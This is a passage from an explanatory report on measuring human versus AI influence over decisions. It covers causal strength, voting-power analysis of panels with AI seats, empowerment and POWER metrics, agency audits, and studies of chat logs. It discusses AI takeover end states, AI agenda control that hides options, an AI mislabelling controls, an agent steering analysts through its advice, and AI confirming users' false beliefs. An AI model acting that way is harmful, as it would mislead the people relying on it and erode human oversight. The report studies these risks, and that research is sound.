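Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that works less well in older people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like giving the same number of doses to people at random, regardless of their age or whether they wanted one. The arrow's strength measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

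They want a measure of strength to meet five conditions:

- If an arrow has zero strength, the diagram must still fit the data without it.
- If there are only two variables, a cause and its effect, the strength must equal their mutual information, which is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other.
- The strength must depend only on how the effect responds to its direct causes and how those causes vary together.
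- It must be at least as large as the information the cause provides about the effect when all the other direct causes are known.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength together, each arrow in it must have zero strength.

Janzing and colleagues use these conditions to show where older measures fail, though they do not claim that every reasonable measure must meet them. Average causal effects and analysis of variance can both miss a cause whose effect reverses depending on another cause. Two variables that do not affect each other can have high mutual information because they share a common cause. Measuring only what a cause adds once the others are known understates a cause that is nearly a copy of another, since it adds almost nothing however strong its effect. This criticism also applies to the ResQu share, which counts only what the human adds once the AI's variables are known.

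Transfer entropy, which is popular for studying events that unfold over time, has a similar problem. It measures how much the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Suppose a user and a chatbot each repeat whatever the other wrote in the previous round. Each completely determines the other's next message, but transfer entropy is zero in both directions because each one's next message can be predicted from its own message two rounds earlier. Anyone using this measure to track how AI and human language influence each other could therefore find the least influence in the cases with the most complete copying.

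Causal strength does not divide an outcome into shares either. When the official reverses 10% of recommendations at random, the outcome has two direct causes, the AI's recommendation and the official's choice of whether to reverse it. The arrow from the recommendation has a strength of 1 bit, because once the official's choice is known, the recommendation fully determines the outcome. The arrow from the official's choice has a strength of 0.47 bits. The two strengths add up to 1.47 bits, but the outcome has an entropy of only 1 bit.

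Like a variance share, the causal strength of AI use falls to zero when everyone uses AI, because replacing actual use with a random draw from the usual pattern then changes nothing. An alternative is channel capacity, the most information a cause could transmit under any distribution of its possible values. Janzing and colleagues describe this as potential rather than actual influence. They prefer to measure actual influence, partly because capacity can depend on values that seldom or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate. But those values matter most when asking what would happen if everyone stopped using AI.

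### What an AI adds and what it passes on

An AI that relays its user's wishes word for word strongly affects what other people read, but the content comes from the user. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. In one example, a late train delays a second train, which delays a third. The second train's total effect includes the delay it passed on from the first, while its intrinsic contribution is only the extra delay that arose on its own part of the route.

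In a structural causal model, each variable's own chance term represents what that variable adds. Its contribution to an outcome Z is the amount by which learning it reduces the uncertainty about Z:

Contribution of j = H(Z | N_T) − H(Z | N_T, N_j)

N_j is the chance term of variable j, and N_T are the chance terms already known. A variable's contribution depends on which chance terms are already known, so the method uses the Shapley value, which averages the contribution over every order in which the terms could become known. The contributions then add up to the entropy of the outcome.

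Suppose a user wants approval in half of all cases and refusal in the other half, and the AI issues the decision.

| What the AI does with the user's wish | User's contribution (bits) | AI's contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Relays it every time | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Ignores it and picks at random | 0 | 1 |
| Reverses it every time | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, learning the user's wish first reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a contribution of 0.53. Learning the wish after finding out whether the AI will reverse it reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to zero, a contribution of 1. The average is 0.77.

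The other two measures have the same values in all four rows, because the AI's decision always determines the outcome. The strength of the arrow from that decision to the outcome is 1 bit, and the ResQu human share is zero. Only intrinsic contribution gives the user credit when the AI passes on the user's choice unchanged.

The measure also gives the user full credit when the AI always does the opposite of what they want. The outcome still depends entirely on the user's wish, and entropy doesn't measure whether people got what they asked for. A train that always adds a ten-minute delay contributes nothing, because the delay never varies. The paper accepts this and treats a constant delay as a fault in the timetable. But an AI that made every user's political messages slightly more hostile would also contribute nothing.

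Different equations can fit the same records but give different contributions for the user and the AI. If the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse each of the user's wishes, the user and the AI get half a bit each. If it ignores the wish and tosses a coin to decide the case, the AI gets the whole bit. The outcomes look equally random either way. The paper defends the distinction by comparing it to encryption. A text scrambled with a random secret key looks like noise, but the text still contributed to the result, since anyone with the key could recover the original. The defence is fair if researchers can inspect how the AI works, but they could not tell which way it used the coin from the decisions alone.

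The contributions also depend on how far back the diagram goes. If a researcher has the AI's messages but not the user's instructions, the AI gets credit for everything it relayed. If the diagram also includes a chatbot that persuaded the user the day before, that chatbot gets credit for part of the user's contribution.

Even with a complete diagram, intrinsic contribution leaves out what people could have done but didn't. In the paper's example, a driver who transports a bank's cash could change the bank's revenue by stealing the money, but contributes nothing to the variation in revenue if no driver ever steals. Likewise, a user who could rewrite any of the AI's messages but always sends them unchanged gets no credit for that ability.

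## Measuring who can decide an outcome

Records of past decisions don't show power that people hold but never use. Two officials might each approve all 1,000 of an AI system's recommendations in a year, one with a working reject button and the other with a button that does nothing. Their records would be identical, so to tell them apart we need to know what would have happened if they had pressed the button.

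### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, models which groups have the power to decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group of decision makers who can settle an outcome whatever the others do. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

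On a panel of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle the outcome. The panel has 16 decisive coalitions: ten groups of three, five groups of four, and the whole panel. Only the ten groups of three are minimal.

Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things over time: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many humans and AI systems those contain. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions change as AI systems replace people on the panel.

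| AI seats | Human seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The human share of seats falls by the same amount with each row, but the number of all-human coalitions falls unevenly. The first AI seat eliminates six of the ten. With two AI seats, people still have a majority, but they can settle an outcome without an AI's vote only if all three of them agree. With three AI seats, people always need an AI's vote, and the AI systems can settle any outcome by voting together.

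The table doesn't show how often the AI systems will vote together. Two copies of the same model might always vote the same way, and would then act as one member with two votes. The panel would then have four minimal coalitions instead of ten: the AI pair with any one of the three people, and the three people together.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which applies Shapley's formula to voting, measures how much the AI pair gains. Members join the "yes" side one at a time in a random order, and the member whose arrival creates a majority is pivotal. A member's voting power is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. The pair is equally likely to join first, second, third or fourth. If it joins first, there are only two votes, and if it joins last, the three people have already won. If it joins second or third, it creates the majority. The pair therefore has 40% of the seats but 50%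 of the voting power. Each person still has one vote, but their voting power falls from 20% to 16.7%.

People can also vote together. If two of the three people always agree, the panel consists of two pairs and one other member, and each pair has a third of the power, as does the other member. If all three people always agree, they have all the power. The index therefore depends on who votes with whom, which a list of seats does not show. An investigator could at least test the AI systems by giving them the same cases and comparing their votes.

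Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state for the loss of human agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The panel reaches it when the three AI seats always vote alike, because those three then decide everything regardless of how the two people vote. But the same description would fit a human dictator, or a panel of five people who must all agree, since the whole panel is then the only decisive coalition. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a warning sign only when considered along with who belongs to them.

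For high-stakes decisions, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. A panel with three AI seats and two human seats could meet this requirement by raising the number of votes needed from three to four. Every decisive coalition would then include at least one person. The two people could together block any proposal, but they still could not adopt one without AI votes.

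### How people could lose decisive power

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, the removal of people from decision-making roles. For example, a panel of five people might shrink to three and then to one because an AI does most of the preparation. The minimal coalitions are all still entirely human, so checking whether they include an AI would not reveal the change, but their size falls from three people to two and then to one.

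AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table. An AI can have this power without a formal seat. For example, if a bank issues a loan only when both a manager and an automated check approve it, every coalition that can issue a loan includes the check.

In AI agenda control, an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. Suppose an AI cuts 40 job applicants to a shortlist of two, and a panel of five people votes on which one to appoint. All ten minimal coalitions on the panel are made up of people, but none of them can appoint any of the other 38 applicants. An analyst who looked only at the vote would conclude that people had complete control.

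An AI could have a similar power without hiding any options, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose three people must choose between plans A, B and C. From best to worst, one ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. A majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The panel votes on two of the plans, then votes between the winner and the remaining plan.

| Opening vote | Winner of the opening vote | Final winner |
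|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | C |
| B against C | B | A |
| C against A | C | B |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the final winner if everyone votes for the plan they prefer each time. The minutes would show that people cast every vote.

### Empowerment

Many decisions involve one person and a machine, with no votes to count. Researchers in robotics and artificial life have a measure for this situation called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the most information that one variable can transmit to another:

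Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors read afterwards, and I is their mutual information. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over actions.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. An official whose software has buttons to approve, refuse, request documents or refer the case to a colleague can produce four results, so the official's empowerment is 2 bits. If the software treats "refer" as "approve", only three results are possible and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If there are only two buttons and the software carries out the wrong instruction 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits.

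Of the two officials who approved everything, the one with a working reject button has 1 bit of empowerment, and the one whose button did nothing has zero. How often they used the button doesn't affect these values, because the formula considers every way they could have acted. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore describes empowerment as potential influence, and its maximum as a way to score a situation rather than a prediction of what the person will do.

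The result can depend on when the person sees what the AI has done. Suppose an AI drafts an approval or a refusal at random, and an official can keep the draft or reverse it. If the official has to choose before seeing the draft, the final decision is random either way, so the official's empowerment is zero. If the official reads the draft first, they can produce either decision, so their empowerment is 1 bit. The original definition of empowerment assumes the agent chooses its actions in advance. *Goal Revelation* instead lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, which suits a person reviewing an AI's work. But an official who has no time to read the draft still has zero empowerment, just like one who can't see it.

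Looking only at the final result can also hide a loss of control. Suppose two officials each set a budget this year and next, with two options each year. The first can choose freely in both years, while for the second, this year's choice fixes next year's. Each can reach two possible results in each year, so both have 1 bit at each point. But the first can produce four different histories and the second only two. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses an abstract version of this problem to criticise empowerment, and acknowledges that counting whole histories could fix it, as *Goal Revelation* now does.

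### POWER and unlabelled controls

Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, which they call POWER. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and they defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In their formula, a goal is a reward function R, which gives each possible state of the world a score:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

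Here s is the present state and V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step, and E averages over many goals.

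If the agent can immediately produce any of n permanent outcomes, and each goal gives every outcome an independent random score between 0 and 1, then POWER is the average highest score, n/(n + 1).

| Outcomes the agent can produce | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

An agent with no choice scores 0.50 rather than zero, because a fixed outcome gets an average score of 0.50. Each extra outcome raises the score by less than the one before, because a new outcome is rarely better than the best one already available.

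POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Suppose the only goal is to have an application approved. If an AI approves every application, applicants have the highest possible POWER even though they can't influence the decision. To address this, Turner and colleagues compare states under many different goals. If one state offers copies of all the options in another, plus more, it has at least as much POWER under at least half of the ways of reassigning scores to outcomes. This supports comparing two states, but the score for each still depends on the goals chosen.

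Neither measure automatically distinguishes important choices from trivial ones. A minister who can choose among 1,000 fonts for a treaty has about 10 bits of empowerment, while one who can choose whether to sign it has 1 bit. With independent random scores, POWER also ranks the choice of fonts higher. An analyst could correct this by giving more weight to goals that concern the treaty itself, but someone would have to choose the weights.

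The best-known difficulty is that empowerment and POWER don't account for whether people understand their options. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone "a remote control to the universe" without saying what the buttons do. If the remote has 16 buttons, each with a different result, its owner has 4 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.94, but can't use the remote to achieve anything in particular.

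Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection with the example of a lottery. Some way of acting would lead a player to choose the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say that the player has the power to win. They therefore replace perfect action in the formula with the best way of acting that the agent knows. Their numerical example has five final outcomes, two of which can each be reached by only one of an astronomical number of actions. If each outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.50 for an agent that knows nothing and acts at random, 0.75 for one that can reach the three easy outcomes, and 0.83 for one that can reach all five.

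Under this version, the owner of the unlabelled remote scores 0.50, the same as someone with no control. This resolves the objection in principle but makes the measure much harder to apply, because an investigator can learn what a system's controls do by inspecting the system, but has to test its users to learn what they understand.

Users may also get their understanding from the AI. If the AI swaps the labels on two buttons, a user who trusts it will always get the outcome they like less, and their score will fall to 0.33, which is worse than with no labels.

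A reply to the forum post makes the same distinction with musical instruments. A program that lets its user specify a sound wave directly can make any sound, but most people are better able to make the music they want with a piano. The post itself contrasts an artist who can produce the particular image they have in mind with someone who generates images by prompting, which it likens to curation. It suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do, as well as how much they can change.

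### When advice settles the decision

Even someone who understands all the options may let an AI choose between them. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial. They asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

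The analysts made four choices about the analysis, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect. Some had already taken a side, and whether they switched depended strongly on which option the agent favoured.

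In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for these four choices correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Another coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured, but with only 50 analysts, its effect was not statistically clear.

Throughout the trial, every analyst could decide the outcome alone, as a decisive coalition of one, and both options remained open. The panel metrics and empowerment would therefore have shown no loss of human power, although coin flips settled most of the choices. The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed this either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

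Because both options were defensible, the analysts had little reason to resist the agent's advice. The trial does not show that they would have followed advice they believed was wrong. Someone who agrees with an adviser after careful thought still has the power to disagree. But if the same agent advises thousands of analysts, its preferences could shape thousands of decisions that humans formally make. The forum post *human empowerment in an ai society* describes a similar problem in centralised institutions, where people may keep their power in principle but lose it in practice because letting the centre take over is convenient.

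### Unwritten rules and reversible decisions

Moon and Boudreaux consider their metrics applicable to many kinds of decision-making. The metrics are easy to apply to a panel with a written voting rule, but few institutions have a complete written account of who can decide what. A company's prices might depend on a sales director, an outside consultant and some software's default settings, with no agreement about whose approval is essential.

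Past decisions may not reveal the rule. If all of a five-member panel's votes have been unanimous, the panel might decide by majority, which gives it ten minimal coalitions, or require unanimity, which gives it one. The voting record won't show which rule applies until members disagree. An analyst could interview the members, but they may not know either if they have never disagreed.

People can also delegate a decision while keeping the power to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that meaningful human agency does not require people to supervise every action. For example, a parliament that can dissolve a panel of five AI systems by majority vote has power over the panel, even though none of the panel's decisive coalitions includes a human. To measure that power, an analyst would have to count the coalitions that can change the panel as well as those that can settle its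 cases.

The same paper uses separate numbers for how much agency people have now and the probability that they will keep or recover it. A country that has temporarily handed a task to AI might score low on present agency but have a good chance of recovering it, while another might have plenty of influence today but be at high risk of losing it permanently.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state might be irreversible: AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Counting coalitions can help show who would have to agree, but it does not measure skills or costs. For this reason, Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making,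 which means maintaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

### Agency audits

Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know about the options an AI has excluded. He proposes watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. Even if each act of delegation is reasonable, thousands of them together may leave no person really deciding anything.

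Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Existing evaluations test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, but not how it affects the people whose decisions it takes part in. Moon and Boudreaux want tests that measure when AI reduces the number of humans in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes or shapes the available options.

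Among the proposed trends, the time people have to decide and the number of tasks an AI handles are fairly direct measures of people's opportunity to intervene. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a fall from 10% to 1% could mean that the AI now makes fewer mistakes, that people have stopped checking, or that overriding it has become too difficult.

These trends would not reveal a missing option, but an audit could look for agenda control by putting some excluded options back at random. In the hiring example, an auditor could add a few applicants the AI had rejected to a random sample of shortlists, without telling the panel which ones. If the panel often chose those applicants, the AI's screening would have been deciding who got the job. The audit requires a record of the rejected applicants, and it would not work if the AI also wrote the summaries that the panel relied on.

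The forum post about the remote control suggests testing whether people are merely rubber-stamping an AI's decisions by sending them cases they ought to flag. Two officials who each override 1% of recommendations might respond very differently to 50 planted errors, with one catching 45 and the other 5. This would measure their practical ability to intervene, which their ordinary records do not show. A reply to the post warns that such tests would focus on failures that are easy to plan for. They could also miss institutional failures, such as when an official correctly identifies an error but the organisation responds too slowly or fears legal liability if it acts.

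## AI and user contributions within single conversations

An ordinary chat with an AI system leaves a log of every message, from which a researcher can often tell who set the goal, who filled in the details, and what the user accepted or changed. But the researcher can't tell from the log what the user would have done without the AI. Shares of contribution calculated from logs therefore measure the AI's presence in the conversation rather than its causal effect, although they can be much more informative than a count of words.

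### Who sets the goal and who fills in the details

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a program that traces where the goals of a joint task came from. The paper illustrates the problem with two students. One types every word of an essay whose thesis came from an AI, while the other dictates every point and has the AI type the essay. A word count would credit the wrong party in both cases.

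CoTrace represents a goal as a desired result plus a list of requirements, each small enough to check separately. The result could be a full-day itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement could be a rest stop after lunch. A language model splits each message into single actions, such as making a request or supplying code, and labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. It then lists the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted each one. Next, it judges which earlier actions influenced each requirement. An action has direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and indirect influence if it only leads the other party to do so. Finally, the program adds up the scores:

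M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

The sum runs over every action a that party p took in role ρ (shaping or executing), and I(a → r) is the influence of that action on requirement r.

Suppose a user mentions that their mother tires easily, and the AI then adds a requirement for a rest stop. The AI influenced the requirement directly and the user influenced it indirectly. If direct influence counts as 1 and indirect influence as 0.5, the user gets a third of the credit, or a fifth if indirect influence counts as 0.25. These weights are invented, but any such calculation needs weights, and the log doesn't contain them.

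Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 publicly available conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did 96–99% of the execution but only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, depending on the task. Their share of the goal-shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They supplied 33% of the individual requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. In technical work, the requirements they supplied included constraints and correctness checks that users rarely mentioned.

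Even when users stated a requirement themselves, they were often reacting to something the AI had done. In a small sample of such cases, 60% came after the AI had delivered a draft or other work, which prompted the user to ask for something more or different. A log shows this order of events, but not whether the user would have thought of the requirement anyway. Finding that out would require rerunning the conversation without the draft, as Keren did with chess games.

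AI agents, which can operate software tools on their own, supplied far fewer requirements than chatbots: 5% in writing, 6% in data analysis and 18% in planning. These lower shares don't show that users had more control, because an agent that picks a statistical method without saying so has made a decision but may leave no stated requirement for CoTrace to count. Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. The assistant supplied 43% of the requirements when it had to send a message before each use of a tool, but only 25% when it could act without one.

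The AI's share also depends on how the user asks. When the simulated user gave only vague directions, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the work.

To see whether people know how much they contribute, the researchers had 10 participants plan a trip with an AI and then look at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. After seeing it, the participants lowered their ratings of their own part in the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a 5-point scale, and raised the AI's by 0.5. Their ratings of how much they had shaped the goals changed by one point on average, but some went up and others down, so the mean rose by only 0.2. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

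The study had few participants, all of whom used AI often. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen. But the result is consistent with the trial of professional analysts, most of whom considered a recommendation more their own than the agent's even though coin flips had decided most of the choices behind it.

### What users do with the answer

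In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what users did with the AI's answers in 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The human led and the AI assisted in 72% of the conversations. The AI worked largely or entirely alone in 18% of all conversations, but in 59% of those about making presentation slides.

Users took the AI's output without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks, but in only 13% of those with the highest stakes, such as drafting contracts. At every level of stakes, they most often reworked the output substantially. Unmodified use may be even rarer, because people can edit the text after they leave the chat. Users appear to take more care when more depends on the result, but leading a conversation doesn't guarantee much influence over its details, since the analysts also led their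 conversations and still mostly followed the agent.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into automation and augmentation. Automation includes directive conversations, where the user hands over a task and the AI completes it with little discussion, and feedback loops, where the user asks for adjustments, such as a more casual tone for an email. Augmentation includes developing a piece of work together with the AI, having the AI check it, and asking for explanations. In its January report, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) gives figures for Claude.ai that imply the following history (a few conversations fit neither group):

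| Month | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Directive conversations, in which users hand over whole tasks, had risen by August 2025, but about half of that rise had reversed three months later. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

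Automation is more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its application programming interface (API). In its September 2025 report, Anthropic put it at 77% of business use. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a sharp fall in API automation by February 2026. Some of this fall may come from the coding agent Claude Code making up more of the traffic, rather than from any change in how people supervise their work. Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks.

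The figures also depend on how researchers group the conversations. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) finds 78.7% augmentation in data from the Economic Index, because it counts feedback loops as augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of the total, so moving them to automation, as Anthropic does, would leave 46.2%. Someone who asks three times for a more casual email could reasonably be described as either collaborating with the AI or correcting it.

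### Delegating a task and losing control of it

The automation share measures how people divide work with an AI, and a high share doesn't mean they have lost control. The clerk who had an AI write up the minutes of a meeting, for example, could still correct every line. Control depends on whether users can tell if the result is what they wanted, and can change it or take the task back if it isn't.

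People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to understand their situation or act on their values.

The number of rounds in a conversation is a poor guide to how much control the user had, partly because it depends on the product. In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic reports that a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in its chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. By this measure, a writer who switched to Claude Code would seem to have given up most of their influence, even if they still edited every line before publishing. Across all kinds of output, a classifier rated the AI's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, on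 a scale of 1 to 5. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different tasks.

The same edition links about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who automated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and reported learning from AI about as often as everyone else. As Anthropic points out, people can lose skills while believing they are learning, so this is only weak evidence that delegation is harmless.

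Delegating work to AI begins to threaten people's control when the AI produces more than they can check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees could still reject any piece of work, but only if they knew it needed attention. Many therefore built tools to monitor the agents, which makes their control depend on what those tools display.

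### Conversations that could disempower users

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their lives, rather than dividing the work between the user and the AI. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, an AI could disempower someone with one sentence confirming a false suspicion about their partner, even though it could write an entire report without doing so.

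A log rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation has features that make disempowerment more likely. A doctor who controls a patient's treatment and explains the illness has this kind of potential too, whether or not the patient comes to any harm. Anthropic gives approximate rates for 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025:

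| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

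Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk is also concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Some conversations showed signs that the potential had become real. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many people would not notice the problem or return to the chat to mention it.

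Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts and seldom pushed back, so the AI was not simply imposing its views. In a typical case of reality distortion, the user voiced a suspicion, the AI confirmed it, and the user built a larger theory on the confirmation. Each message responded to the one before, so dividing the cause of the resulting belief between the user and the AI would raise the same problem as dividing the 4-point interaction in the report example.

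Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase.

A change in who gives ratings, and why, might explain more of the increase. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 with disempowerment potential and 500 with complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750, and the same 20 conversations rise from 2% of it to 2.7%. The researchers could not separate this effect from a real increase.

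Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. They did so less often when they appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgments or scripts, often with regret. But those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A company that relied on user satisfaction would therefore miss some of the people whose judgment the AI had affected most.

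### Who does the labelling, and whose conversations they are

All of these studies used AI models to label the conversations, because there were too many for people to read. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, and this measure counts it as agreement when one rater chooses "moderate" and the other "severe". Small error rates also greatly affect estimates of rare events. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the 0.076% measured for severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

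Shao and colleagues tested each of their labelling schemes on 10 conversations from a public dataset. The classifier's labels initially matched the human labels 56% of the time, and the researchers refined its instructions until they all matched. This makes the definitions clearer, but it doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be on other conversations.

Even with better labels, researchers could not tell from a chat what happened after it. A user might reject a draft the next morning, or send it and lose a friend. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow one person's growing dependence over several months.

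Claude's users are not typical of society either. About 40% of the conversations in the December sample involved software development, and women made up only 12% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers have had to choose between analyses that answer a company's own questions and public datasets that contain too much casual use. Shao and colleagues could ask their own questions, but Anthropic ran the analysis and gave them only grouped results. Usage logs also leave out people who don't use AI, although the launch on Freelancer.com shows that other people's use can affect them. The logs could still be part of a wider monitoring system.

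### The dispute over percentage credit

Two papers from autumn 2026 question whether anyone should divide joint work into percentages. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Tian and Narayanan (2026) argue that for mathematical research done with AI, a split between human and machine "lacks a stable interpretation" unless somebody specifies what it measures. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance can all give different answers. An AI might supply one short lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) that removes the main obstacle in a long human proof, but it might have found that lemma only because a human first simplified the problem. Tian and Narayanan would prefer researchers to describe what the AI did at each stage: formulating the question, solving it, checking the solution and explaining it.

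Their objection does not apply to every percentage. CoTrace's share of requirements measures something specific, and researchers could compare it across tasks or years if they used the same method. But it can't be used to determine how much credit someone deserves. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review the same students' chat logs with CoTrace. The two saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, yet one gave a student a 0 and the other left that student's original score of 100 unchanged.

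Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a record of contributions is evidence, but doesn't determine whether the AI's part was acceptable or who should answer for a mistake. Ye is most concerned about "unowned judgment", where an AI shapes a decision that nobody is prepared to stand behind. For example, one peer reviewer might use AI to polish a criticism they fully understand, while another might submit an AI's criticism they couldn't defend. Both are formally responsible for their reviews, but only the first owns the judgment.

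More detailed records could make matters worse, because people who would lose credit if their AI use were recorded have a reason to move to private tools that leave no record their employer can see. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. Ye therefore wants institutions to protect honest disclosure and to identify the decisions that a person must be able to explain, endorse and correct.

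But asking people to explain a decision may not be enough, because they can repeat the AI's arguments, as most of the analysts did. A journal editor who wanted to know whether a reviewer understood an objection could pass on the author's reply and ask the reviewer to answer it without the AI.

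## Evidence on information and political opinion

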